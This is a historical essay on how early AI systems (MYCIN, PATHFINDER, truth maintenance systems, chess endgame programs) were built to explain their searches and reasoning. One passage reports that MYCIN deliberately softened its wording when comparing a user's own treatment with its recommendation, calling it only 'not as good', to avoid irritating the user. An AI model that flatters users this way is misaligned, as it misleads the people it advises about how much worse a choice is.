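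There is no record of hospital use to compare with these findings. The builders had intended to test MYCIN on the wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978, even though studies had found its decisions excellent. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, which few physicians were willing to do. The builders also came to think that the explanations were too narrow for a doctor to see quickly why MYCIN reasoned as it did.

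## Medical programs whose search was redesigned so that it could be explained

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands relied on a history tree that covered its diagnosis but not its choice of drugs, which ran in separate Lisp code. By 1977, William Clancey had replaced that code with a search designed to keep records a doctor could question. PATHFINDER, a 1980s program that helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes, had all the numbers used to choose each question it asked, but pathologists still found its behaviour confusing.

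### Ranking, proposing and testing drugs

MYCIN chose treatments for a list of organisms that were probably causing the infection. Doctors want the best drug for each organism, but they also want to prescribe as few drugs as possible, because drugs interact, have toxic side effects and cost money. The best drugs for four organisms may be four different drugs, but a patient usually needs no more than two. According to Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, the original program had no general scheme for balancing these aims. The programmers patched it for one special case after another until they could no longer tell how a change would affect its advice. It also became harder to keep the records needed to explain its decisions later, and the logic was too confusing to explain easily in any case, so they started again.

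Clancey wanted the program to use judgments that physicians could supply and would recognise, so he decided against mathematical scoring. In the first of the new search's three stages, MYCIN ranked the drugs for each organism separately, as first, second or third choices. A typical rule made a drug a third choice if the organism grown from the patient's sample appeared resistant to it. The ranking also took account of toxicity and the wish to reserve some drugs for more serious diseases and to continue treatment already under way.

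In the second stage, MYCIN proposed combinations of drugs by following a fixed list of instructions, which began like this:

| Instruction | Combination to propose |
|---|---|
| 1 | a single first-choice drug |
| 2 | two first-choice drugs |
| 3 | a first-choice drug with a second-choice drug |
| 4 | a first-choice drug with a third-choice drug |

In the third stage, MYCIN tested each proposal. It first checked that the drugs covered all the most likely organisms, since a drug that is the first choice against one organism may be useless against another. It then rejected any proposal with two drugs of the same class, such as gentamicin and streptomycin, because their effects overlap. It checked last for allergies, pregnancy and other reasons not to give the patient a drug, because these checks took the most computation. MYCIN recommended the first proposal that passed all three tests.

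Stopping there was sound pruning by MYCIN's own criteria. The order of the instructions defined which combinations were better, so a later instruction could not produce a better one. But two combinations that fitted the same instruction counted as equal, and MYCIN presumably chose whichever it proposed first.

Clancey reports that the new program made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients. He also credits the new framework with improving the program's performance, so in this case making the program explainable did not make its advice worse.

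### Records for each drug and each pass

As it searched, MYCIN attached to each drug a record of the decisions that affected it. Some decisions were permanent, such as the ranking of drugs for an organism. Others, such as including a drug in a particular combination, applied only to one pass through the cycle of proposing and testing. Many passes failed. To separate their events from those that led to the final recommendation, MYCIN labelled each record with the pass it came from and kept track of which pass had produced the recommendation.

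A separate program, CHRONICLER, answered questions using these records and a diagram of the stages that a drug went through during the search. At each stage, a favourable finding moved the drug to the next stage and an unfavourable one removed it. Any drug that MYCIN prescribed must have had a favourable finding at every stage, and CHRONICLER printed these findings as the reasons. TEIRESIAS had no description of MYCIN's workings, but CHRONICLER's diagram described this part of the program.

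Storage was not a serious problem. MYCIN had to track fewer than 50 drugs and fewer than 25 strategies that might apply to them. Users also had only one basic question, which was why MYCIN had or had not prescribed a particular drug for a particular organism.

### Penicillin, and ampicillin with gentamicin

One user asked why MYCIN had not suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus. CHRONICLER found in the record that penicillin had been judged unfavourably because it was not definite that the organism was sensitive to it, while the organism was definitely sensitive to other drugs. When the user asked for details, CHRONICLER listed those drugs, including vancomycin and cephalothin, and gave the numbers of the two rules involved. It then showed that penicillin had been on the initial list because it was a treatment of choice for this organism in meningitis.

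MYCIN had considered penicillin but dropped it during the ranking, before testing it for allergies and other risks. The record gave a sufficient reason for the rejection but could not show whether penicillin would have passed those tests. Similarly, the program in the alpha-beta example had enough information to reject move B but did not find its exact value.

Another user asked why MYCIN had not recommended ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*. This time CHRONICLER had no unfavourable finding to report. MYCIN replied that the pair was a plausible choice and was "not explicitly rejected", but that the best therapy did not include it. MYCIN had stopped at instruction 3 and had not generated the later combinations, so even a complete log could not have shown what was wrong with a treatment built around this pair. MYCIN therefore invited the user to enter a complete treatment to compare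 with its own.

The user chose gentamicin for the staphylococcus and for a klebsiella, and ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*. The user entered nothing for a fourth organism, a pseudomonas, and MYCIN pointed out that gentamicin would cover it. MYCIN found no reason to withhold these drugs from the patient and went on to compare the two treatments. For the three likeliest organisms, the choices were:

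| Organism | User's treatment | MYCIN's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Staphylococcus | Gentamicin (second choice) | Gentamicin (second choice) |
| *E. coli* | Ampicillin with gentamicin (first choice) | Chloramphenicol (first choice) |
| Klebsiella | Gentamicin (third choice) | Chloramphenicol with gentamicin (first choice) |

For this comparison, MYCIN gave each drug its lowest rank against any of the organisms it covered. Both treatments combined gentamicin with a first-choice drug, so the result depended on gentamicin's rank. The user relied on gentamicin alone against the klebsiella, for which it was a third choice. MYCIN's treatment used gentamicin only where it was at least a second choice. The user's treatment therefore matched instruction 4, while MYCIN's matched instruction 3, which was better because it came earlier in the list.

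Because the list had a fixed order, MYCIN could count the drugs of each rank in any treatment a doctor entered and use those counts to find the treatment's place in the list. It could do this without searching again, even if its original search had not generated that treatment.

The method could show which treatment ranked higher and which drug made the difference, but not how much worse the other treatment would be for the patient. MYCIN's wording didn't show this either. In another session, a user asked for the next best treatment without chloramphenicol. MYCIN removed the drug and ran the search again, much as modern planning programs do when a user asks about an option the program did not choose. Like the ampicillin treatment, the new treatment had one first-choice and one third-choice drug, so both matched the same instruction. MYCIN called the new treatment "substantially inferior"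 to its original recommendation, but told the user with the ampicillin treatment only that it was "not as good". Clancey explains in a footnote that it seemed best to phrase comparisons with a user's own choice as positively as possible, to avoid irritating the user.

CHRONICLER also had trouble with doctors' questions, which tended to be short, such as "Why ampicillin?", and did not specify the organism or the recommendation they meant. It also could not explain why one of its criteria had not applied. For example, MYCIN normally gave preference to a drug that the patient was already taking. If MYCIN ranked such a drug lower because the organism was only moderately sensitive to it, CHRONICLER could not explain that this had outweighed the usual preference. Each criterion was a sentence with blanks for the names of the drug and organism, and CHRONICLER could not break it into parts.

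MYCIN's diagnostic rules omitted some medical reasons altogether. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a rule that combines carbenicillin with a drug such as tobramycin against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The rule omits the reason for the combination, which is that the two drugs work better together than separately.

### Questions that were hard to justify

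Davis had doubted that a program calculating probabilities could tell a doctor anything useful if interrupted. Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Lawrence Fagan of Stanford began work on such a program, PATHFINDER, in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, most visible under a microscope. A pathologist entered some features of a tissue sample, and the program listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and suggested what to look for next.

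General pathologists often needed help diagnosing lymphomas. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 cases in which experts had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

The first version of PATHFINDER took its questions from a fixed path through its rules. Nathwani found this frustrating because many of the questions were irrelevant to telling apart the diseases still on the list. His colleagues therefore rebuilt the program so that the current list of diseases determined the next question. At first, the new program suggested the feature that would provide the most information (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989, *Update on the Pathfinder Project*). This method treated every disease as equally serious and every test as equally expensive.

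A small example shows why such questions can be hard to justify. Suppose four diseases are equally likely, of which A, B and C are benign and D is malignant, and the pathologist can answer any yes-or-no question with certainty. The most informative first question splits the diseases evenly, perhaps with A and D on one side and B and C on the other. It provides 1 bit of information, while asking whether the disease is malignant provides only 0.81. A program that maximises information will therefore choose the even split. The accurate explanation for this choice is that the question halves the list. A and D may have nothing else in common, and half the time the pathologist will still not know whether the disease is malignant.

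Later versions also took the consequences of a wrong diagnosis into account. The builders asked Nathwani how bad it would be to have each disease and receive a diagnosis of each of the others. From his answers, PATHFINDER calculated the value V of observing a feature f:

V(f) = Σ p(r) × [U(best diagnosis given r) − U(current diagnosis given r)]

Here the sum runs over all possible results r of the observation, p(r) is the probability of r, and U is how good a diagnosis would be on average, given r. PATHFINDER then subtracted the cost of making the observation and recommended the feature with the highest remaining value. To find each U, it added up the consequences for every disease on the list, so for a feature with five possible results it combined several hundred numbers into one. All of these numbers were available for inspection, but few pathologists could have learned much from them.

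Heckerman recalls in his memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), that even Nathwani, the expert who supplied the probabilities, found it difficult to think about how a finding distinguished among all the diseases at once. Comparing two at a time was easier, and the builders used such comparisons to explain PATHFINDER's questions. In one consultation, the program suggested looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. It drew a bar for each possible result, showing how it would change the balance between the two most likely diseases, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of the lymph node's follicles. The balance would move slightly towards the benign condition if the cells were absent, and strongly towards AIDS if they were present or prominent.

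A pathologist could understand this graph at a glance, but it showed only the top two diseases. If PATHFINDER had chosen a feature mainly because it separated the third disease from the fourth, the graph would not have shown that reason.

### Grouping the diseases

While testing early versions of the program, its builders noticed that users tended to think in broader categories than the program used, and liked to work through the parts of a problem in a particular order. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues set out to simplify the program's search for information so that it could justify its advice, as they describe in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy*. They asked several pathologists how they divided up a diagnosis, and the answers produced several hierarchies. Each hierarchy split one large problem into a series of smaller ones, from broad groups of diseases down to individual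 diseases.

PATHFINDER could then treat a group of diseases as a single possibility. This was straightforward because the program assumed that each sample had only one disease, so a group's probability was the sum of its members' probabilities. The assumption is reasonable for lymph nodes, where two diseases in the same patient almost always affect different nodes or different parts of one. The program could choose questions to distinguish benign from malignant diseases, and postpone the choice between individual malignant diseases. According to Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, it could also present the evidence for and against classes such as inflammatory, infectious and malignant disease. Users could choose among different ways of grouping the list.

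Because PATHFINDER used the groups to choose its questions, it could truthfully explain those questions in terms of groups. Leaving the search alone and changing only the explanations would have been easier, but some of the explanations would have been false. In the example with four diseases, a program that chose its first question to halve the list might have explained it to the pathologist as a way to find out whether the disease was malignant. That explanation would have sounded sensible, but it would not have been the reason for the question.

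### The cost in questions and computation

Choosing questions by group can make a diagnosis take longer. With the four diseases, a program that halves the list each time always needs two questions. A program that must first ask whether the disease is malignant finishes after one question a quarter of the time. Otherwise, three benign diseases remain, and it needs another 1⅔ questions on average. Its overall average is 1 + ¾ × 1⅔ = 2¼ questions, an eighth more than with halving.

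Grouping can also hide a useful feature. Suppose the malignant group contains two equally common diseases, and a feature appears in 90% of cases of one and 10% of cases of the other. The feature then appears in half of the malignant cases. If it also appears in half of the benign cases, it is useless for telling the two groups apart, although it would separate the two malignant diseases well. The program won't ask about it until it has settled on the malignant group.

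The project's formal evaluation used 53 cases to compare a version of PATHFINDER that allowed for relationships among features with one that treated the features as independent. Heckerman and his colleagues found that the first version was more accurate. Nathwani rated its lists of probabilities 8.94 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.99 for the second version. Heckerman's group also calculated the harm from worse diagnoses in micromorts, each equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average was 16 for the first version and 340 for the second. The evaluation did not measure how many extra questions a pathologist had to answer because of the grouping.

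An informal test suggests that the number may have been small. Heckerman and colleagues made a version of PATHFINDER that considered only whether a diagnosis correctly identified the disease as benign or malignant, and they report that it often recommended similar features to the full version. If so, a program that started with this distinction would often have asked much the same questions anyway. However, they give no counts, and they were testing how much the consequences of a wrong diagnosis affected the questions, not how much the hierarchy did.

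PATHFINDER's ungrouped search wasn't perfectly efficient either. With n features still to observe, there are more than 2ⁿ possible plans for observing them, so the program looked only one question ahead. It could miss two features that were useful only together. A sensible hierarchy might even have helped in some of these cases, by leading the program to ask a question whose value became clear only later.

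*Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, by Horvitz and Klein, looks back on the earlier work and reports that grouping by physicians' hierarchies made the program faster as well as easier to explain. An explainable search therefore probably required extra time from the pathologist at the microscope, rather than from the computer.

Unlike MYCIN, PATHFINDER led to a product that doctors used. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version called INTELLIPATH in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992. It also came with a library of images and an automatic report writer, so its sales are weak evidence that pathologists wanted explanations.

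### Where the categories came from

Both redesigns depended on categories that doctors already used: first-choice drugs, drug classes and reasons not to give a drug for physicians, and groups of similar diseases for pathologists. PATHFINDER's first version had shown that a fixed order of questions was not enough to make the search explainable.

The physicians who advised Clancey had not put their considerations in order and were not sure how to settle conflicts between them, so he and his colleagues imposed a framework. When MYCIN's output showed that a treatment matched a later instruction, it accurately described the program's reasoning, but the physicians had not worked out the order of the instructions themselves. Clancey expected doctors who disagreed with the criteria to feel free to reject the advice.

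Experts could disagree about the meaning of even well-known medical terms. One of PATHFINDER's experts called Sternberg-Reed cells, a sign of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten. Four experts had to agree on definitions before the program could use such terms, and Nathwani decided the cases they could not settle.

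Horvitz and Klein later tried to produce categories automatically with a program called TUBA, which grouped possibilities if confusing them would do little harm. From PATHFINDER's figures on the consequences of misdiagnosis, it produced some groups that doctors would recognise, such as treatments for infection and treatments for Hodgkin's lymphomas. It also sorted the rooms of a university department for an imaginary robot that collected rubbish. When the robot's priority was to collect as much as possible, TUBA grouped hallways with offices and classrooms. When the priority was to avoid disturbing people, it grouped hallways with stairwells, and restrooms with offices and classrooms. Such groups could simplify a search, but "office, classroom or restroom" would mean little to anyone who didn't know what the designers had asked the robot to avoid.

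## Truth maintenance systems, which record why a line of reasoning failed

MYCIN stored its reasons so that people could read them. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes an MIT program that worked out voltages and currents in electronic circuits. For each fact it deduced, the program stored a justification, a link to the rule and earlier facts that produced it. An engineer could read the justifications to see how the rules applied to a circuit. The program also used the justifications to decide what to try next when its reasoning failed.

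### Going back to the latest choice

Programs usually recovered from a contradiction by chronological backtracking. The program undoes its latest choice, erases everything it has derived since, and tries the next option. When the options run out, it undoes the choice before that. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) gives the example of a program that has accepted a hundred statements and meets a contradiction when it adds one more. It withdraws statement 100, then statement 99, and so on, trying again each time. If statement 1 is at fault, the program withdraws all hundred statements to remove it.

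*Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) uses a small design problem to show what this wastes. An engineer's program must choose a general strategy (A or B), a material (C or D) and a method of sizing the parts (E or F). Strategy A can't be used with material C, or strategy B with sizing method E. Whenever D and F occur together, the program has to run a long stress calculation. Suppose the program must also choose between two paint colours (G or H), which affect nothing else, and that it checks a design only after making all four choices.

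| Designs, in order | Chronological backtracking | Backtracking with stored reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ACEG | fails (A with C) | fails (A with C) |
| ACEH, ACFG, ACFH | fail for the same reason | skipped |
| ADEG, ADEH | work | work |
| ADFG, ADFH | work, after the stress calculation | work, after the stress calculation |
| BCEG | fails (B with E) | fails (B with E) |
| BCEH | fails for the same reason | skipped |
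| BCFG, BCFH | work | work |
| BDEG, BDEH | fail for the same reason | skipped |
| BDFG, BDFH | work, after a second stress calculation | work, using the earlier result |

With chronological backtracking, the program discovers that A doesn't go with C and that B doesn't go with E four times each. When the strategy and material conflict, it first changes the paint, which isn't part of the conflict. It also runs the stress calculation twice, because it erases the result when it backtracks to the first choice. The result depends only on D and F and would still hold, but the program's records don't show this.

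### Going back to a choice that matters

After the first failure, a program that stores its reasons instead follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the choices that produced it, A and C. It stores these two as a nogood, a set of assumptions known to be contradictory together. It then goes straight back to the more recent choice, C, and changes it to D. From then on, the program rejects any set of choices that contains a nogood. Stallman and Sussman called this method dependency-directed backtracking, and modern solvers for logic problems use the same idea, now called clause learning.

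In the design problem, the program checks ten designs instead of sixteen, runs one stress calculation instead of two, and finds the same eight workable designs. The difference grows quickly with the number of irrelevant choices. With ten choices like the paint instead of one, chronological backtracking would check 4,096 failing designs, and dependency-directed backtracking would still check two.

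De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, compares methods on a similar problem, where each of three two-way choices leads to a long calculation. Working through all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, and a program that keeps its results needs only 6.

The method gains less when a program detects contradictions early. Forbus and de Kleer wrote a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can capture another. It checks the board after every queen, so any conflict involves the latest queen, and chronological backtracking returns to the right choice. The program still had to try 15,720 placements to find the 92 solutions for eight queens.

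Nogoods also help answer why-not questions. If a user asks why the program didn't propose ACFH, it can reply that A and C are incompatible, and its justifications show why, even though it never built that design. But the answer may leave out other reasons. In de Kleer's problem, the first combination breaks two constraints at once, and a program that stopped at the first contradiction it found would record only one of them.

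### Beliefs that are *in* or *out*

Stallman and Sussman had built their record-keeping into one particular system. Doyle's proposal for a master's thesis at MIT, *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (1976), set out a more general scheme, which became the truth maintenance system, a separate component that can serve many kinds of reasoning program. The reasoning program makes the deductions and passes each one to the truth maintenance system as a justification. The truth maintenance system works out which beliefs currently have support.

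*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a system that marks a belief as *in* if at least one of its justifications is valid, and as *out* otherwise. Being *out* does not mean a belief is false, because a statement and its negation are both *out* when the system has no evidence either way. The system also does not allow circular support, so two beliefs can't be *in* only because each justifies the other.

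The most common kind of justification has two lists of beliefs. It is valid when everything on the first list is *in* and everything on the second is *out*. The second list lets a program make assumptions, which hold unless there is reason to believe otherwise. Doyle mentions choosing a day for a meeting as a possible use. Suppose a program assumes that a meeting will be on Monday and in Room 1, and is then told that a choir has Room 1 on Mondays.

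| Belief | Condition for being *in* | At first | After backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Monday | "not Monday" is *out* | *in* | *out* |
| Not Monday | none at first | *out* | *in* |
| The meeting is on Tuesday | "not Monday" is *in* and "not Tuesday" is *out* | *out* | *in* |
| The meeting is in Room 1 | "not Room 1" is *out* | *in* | *in* |
| The choir has Room 1 on Mondays | always | *in* | *in* |

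The system traces the contradiction back to two assumptions, Monday and Room 1. It keeps the choir's booking, because Doyle's method looks for the fault only among assumptions and treats everything else as correct. It stores Monday and Room 1 together as a nogood. To remove one of them, it justifies "not Monday" with the nogood and the fact that the meeting is in Room 1. "Not Monday" is now *in*, Monday is *out*, and Tuesday takes its place.

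The program keeps the nogood after the contradiction has gone, so it won't try the same pair again. But the nogood depends on the choir's booking, so if somebody deletes the booking, the nogood loses its support, "not Monday" goes *out* again, and the meeting returns to Monday without a new search.

The same links supply explanations. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, says the basic material of an explanation is straightforward to obtain from the system's records. If a user asks why the meeting isn't on Monday, the program can answer that Monday clashes with Room 1 and that the meeting is in Room 1. If the user then asks about the clash, the program can cite the choir. Davis wanted explanations at an adjustable level of detail, and a nogood helps by giving the result of a chain of reasoning without the intermediate steps.

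### Which assumption to give up

The records don't show why the program moved the meeting to another day and kept the room, when moving it to Room 2 would have removed the contradiction equally well. The nogood shows that the program had to drop at least one of the two assumptions, but it doesn't determine which. In one arrangement that Doyle describes, the program drops its default choice and may pick the replacement at random from the other alternatives.

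According to Shapiro, truth maintenance systems are good at finding the beliefs that may have caused a contradiction, but it is much less clear how they should choose which one to give up. SNeBR, a system he built with João Martins, lists the candidates and leaves the decision to the user. Another system, SNePSwD, lets the user rank beliefs by importance and follows the ranking where it can. It could then truthfully report the ranking as its reason for giving up a belief. Philosophers and logicians who study belief change have also proposed giving up whichever belief takes the fewest others with it, though Shapiro knew of no working system that did this.

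### Rival solutions side by side

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. While the meeting is on Tuesday in Room 1, the alternative of Monday in Room 2 is *out*, and the program can't examine the two together. De Kleer objected that a problem solver often needs to compare equally plausible solutions, as when a doctor weighs one diagnosis against another. Returning to an earlier set of beliefs is also hard, because the only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards.

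His alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, gives every conclusion a label, which lists each minimal set of assumptions that supports it. A set is minimal if no smaller set in the label is contained in it. Suppose a program works with five assumptions, A to E, and already knows that A, B and E are contradictory together. It has reached two conclusions:

- x + y = 1, which follows from {A, B} and also from {B, C, D}
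- x = 1, which follows from {A, C} and also from {D, E}

It deduces from these two equations that y = 0. To find the label for this conclusion, the system combines each set that supports the first equation with each set that supports the second.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| {A, B} with {A, C} | {A, B, C}, kept |
| {A, B} with {D, E} | {A, B, D, E}, dropped because it contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
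| {B, C, D} with {A, C} | {A, B, C, D}, dropped because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} with {D, E} | {B, C, D, E}, kept |

The label for y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}, so a user can read directly which assumptions would make y equal 0. A user who doubts A can see that the conclusion still follows without it, as long as D and E hold. Doubting B is more serious, since B appears in both sets.

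Contradictory conclusions can stay in the database together because each has its own label. In the meeting example, the program would store Monday in Room 1 as a nogood and keep both Tuesday in Room 1 and Monday in Room 2 as possible solutions. The user could compare them without a new search. MYCIN, by contrast, had to run its search again when a user asked for a treatment without chloramphenicol.

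The idea came partly from De Kleer's earlier work on finding faults in circuits. His program assumed that each component worked, predicted the measurements, and looked for predictions that contradicted each other. A contradiction meant that at least one of the components those predictions relied on was faulty. The program needed to keep conflicting predictions and record which components each one relied on, and Doyle's system made this difficult.

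Shapiro points out that justifications are still useful because labels alone do not record the steps between the assumptions and the conclusion. De Kleer's system stored both labels and justifications, so it could give the assumptions at once and the derivation on request.

### The cost of keeping every context

A context is a consistent set of assumptions together with everything that follows from it. With n assumptions there can be up to 2ⁿ contexts. De Kleer's system never lists them all, but labels can still become very long. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each available from either of two suppliers. To conclude that a factory can build the machine, a program needs 21 justifications, two for each part and one for the whole machine. The label for that conclusion contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets of assumptions, one for each combination of suppliers. With twenty parts there are 41 justifications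 and more than a million sets.

The label follows entirely from the justifications, so the system stores a great deal of redundant information to answer questions quickly. De Kleer thought the overhead was usually acceptable and considered the system practical even with a thousand assumptions. Most contradictions involve only a few assumptions, so one small nogood can rule out an enormous number of contexts. He argued that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every combination, unless the problem takes exponential work to set up or has exponentially many solutions. The machine with two suppliers for every part has exponentially many solutions, as do many real design problems.

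Long labels were a practical difficulty by 1991. In *CATMS*, Collins and DeCoste (1991) describe a version of de Kleer's system that can replace a whole label with a single assumption. They report large savings when they substituted it for the original in an existing program. The compression reduces work during the search but can shift some of that work to later queries, which then take longer to answer.

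De Kleer's own program also discarded records to save space. When it found a general nogood, it deleted the more specific ones that the general one covered, which lost no information about what was possible. It could also delete an assumption that had proved contradictory, along with every nogood that mentioned it. It did the same with assumptions that no longer affected the conclusions drawn from them. De Kleer reports that about 30% of assumptions typically qualified for deletion. The remaining records might not show that the program had ever considered them.

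Forbus and de Kleer advise against using a truth maintenance system when repeating deductions takes less computation than looking them up. They also warn that the system keeps old justifications in case they become valid again, so a program that often revises its conclusions fills its database with facts it no longer needs. Somebody asking about an abandoned line of reasoning might need those facts, but the program has to store them whether or not anybody asks.

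### Why the search looked there

A nogood shows why a combination is impossible, but many choices in a search are between options that are all possible. If the design program had stopped at its first success, it would have returned ADEG, because that was the first workable design in its search order. A user who asked why it hadn't returned BDFH would find no nogood against that design and no justification for preferring ADEG.

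Doyle regarded it as an advantage that the reasons recorded for a fact include only the facts used to derive it, and not the order in which the program worked. The program could then revise its beliefs without errors caused by accidents of timing. De Kleer likewise notes that his labels are the same whatever order the assumptions and justifications arrive in. Two searches that took different routes can therefore end with identical labels, so the labels don't show which route a program took.

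A truth maintenance system also has no record of unsuccessful attempts unless they end in a contradiction. MYCIN stored the number of the clause that had stopped each rule, but a truth maintenance system normally receives only the deductions that succeed. De Kleer reports that programs therefore had difficulty identifying which failed rules might succeed under different assumptions, so most of them simply ran the rules again.

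According to Doyle, many problem-solving programs spend much of their computation on control decisions, which determine which deductions to make, but the justifications describe only the deductions themselves. De Kleer required the reasoning program to report its control decisions to the truth maintenance system. He wanted to prevent the program from missing solutions or repeating work, but the reports could also have helped a person reconstruct the search.

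Doyle had earlier suggested recording goals as facts with justifications. In his example, a program has a rule that humans are fallible and the facts that Socrates and Turing are human. When given the goal of finding somebody fallible, it adds the goal of finding a human and records the first goal and the rule as the justification. A user could then learn why the program was looking for humans, much as a doctor could by typing WHY in MYCIN. However, the justification for "Socrates is fallible" includes only the rule and the fact that he is human. To learn why the program had considered whether he was fallible, the user would have to look up the goal separately.

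Programmers can put preferences into the records in a similar way. Doyle describes chains of justifications in which the program adopts each option only after something has ruled out the one before, as with Monday and Tuesday in the meeting example. The chain shows why the program moved on to Tuesday. The order comes from a heuristic estimate or from the programmer, and unless somebody records a reason for it, the records don't show why the program tried Monday first.

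## Chess machines and the dispute over Deep Blue's logs

In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories demonstrated a program that played one chess endgame perfectly but stored no reasons for its moves. The endgame was king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can win from almost any starting position. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, used the program as a warning about computers that people cannot follow. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, explains that Thompson had the machine work out in advance what to do in each of the about four million possible positions and store the answers in a look-up table.

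Programs build such tables backwards. Alen Shapiro describes the usual method in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). The program first marks the positions that White has clearly won, then works back one move at a time. With White to move, a position is a win if at least one move leads to a winning position. With Black to move, it is a win for White only if every legal move leads to one, so the program counts Black's moves, crosses off each one that leads to a win for White, and marks the position as won when none remain.

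At a conference in Toronto, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against Thompson's table. According to Michie's report, which van Emden and Vellino reprint in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they could not win despite many attempts. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the program's defence, but could get no explanation from the program or Thompson. Michie concluded that the program had "no conceptual interface".

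Thompson's program had worked through every position, so pruning wasn't the cause. A table of this kind can also store how many moves each win takes, so a player can look up exactly how much worse one move is than another. But it doesn't contain statements like "White must now drive the king to the edge of the board", the sort of answer Berliner and Day wanted.

### The human window

Michie placed Thompson's table at one end of a range of programs that are equally correct but balance memory and calculation differently. At the other end is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end of the game. It needs very little memory but an enormous amount of calculation.

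A person could easily look up moves in the table, but would not learn why any of them were good. The searching program is easy to understand, since it consists of little more than the rules, but nobody could carry out its search in their head. Between the two are programs that people can both understand and carry out, a range Michie called the human window. For example, a chess expert can divide the queen-and-rook ending into stages, each with its own goal. The program then needs enough memory to recognise the stages, and only has to search as far as the next goal.

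Van Emden and Vellino argue that such programs also make the best use of cheap computers, because the table needs a large memory and the full search needs a fast processor. They concede that this is now true only in theory, since even the cheapest computer on sale can hold Thompson's table. A programmer who wants perfect play in this ending therefore has no financial reason to make the program readable.

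Michie's main reason was safety. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company automated a mill that rolled hot steel slabs into thin sheet. The rollers had to run at closely matched speeds, and a mistake could bring the whole line to a costly stop. The company kept its human operators to override the computer if something went wrong. They couldn't understand what it was doing, and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed. Shapiro adds that productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls, and that an enquiry recommended displays to help operators predict and understand the computer's decisions.

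This was only one mill, and its computer used mathematical models of the process rather than a search like Thompson's. But operators would have the same difficulty with any program whose good decisions can look like mistakes. Michie expected the problem to arise in air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where the consequences could be much worse.

### Rules that a chess master could read

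Michie's group hoped that a computer could write readable rules from examples people gave it. Ross Quinlan, a visitor to Stanford, had written a suitable program, ID3, in 1978 for an exercise that Michie set his students. ID3 took solved examples and produced a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. It built a tree from a few examples, looked for others that the tree got wrong, added some of those and built a new tree.

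Quinlan tried ID3 on positions with a king and rook against a king and knight, to determine whether the side with the knight would lose within three moves (counting each side's moves separately). Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that ID3 produced a tree with 84 tests in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. But a chess master who examined the tree could not understand any part of it. Michie feared that cheap, automatically written programs of this kind would come to control dangerous machinery. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, had already proposed that machine learning should aim to be intelligible, as well as accurate and fast.

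Alen Shapiro's answer was structured induction, in which a chess expert divides the problem into named subproblems and keeps dividing them until a programmer can write a simple test for each part. A version of ID3 then uses the expert's examples to produce a short decision tree for each subproblem, starting with those at the lowest level.

Shapiro applied the method to an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions, and the program had to determine whether White could win each one. The chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write a complete set of rules for this by hand. His solution had nine small trees. The top tree included tests for whether White could safely capture the rook and whether Black could delay the pawn's promotion. A tree below it covered the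 ways of causing a delay, such as putting White in check.

Shapiro and two students in Illinois produced the first version in about four weeks of work. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied more examples to try to break it. Shapiro saved each version and later compared them all with a complete table of the endgame, which was not available until the fourth version was ready.

| Version | Examples supplied so far | Positions classified wrongly |
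|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The program could print each test as it ran, with the result in English, so the experts could see which test had gone wrong. Shapiro used this commentary to correct the last fifteen errors in two hours. Errors of similar difficulty had previously taken about twenty times as long. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table, which listed a position as a win when White could not avoid a draw.

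In one position, the full commentary ran to more than a dozen questions and answers. Shapiro also wrote a shorter version by hand, leaving out every test that had made no difference. In it, he explained that Black's king guarded a key square, which let Black threaten a double attack and delay the promotion, so White could not win. Kopec preferred the short version. A reader who suspected that one of the omitted tests mattered could ask for the full one.

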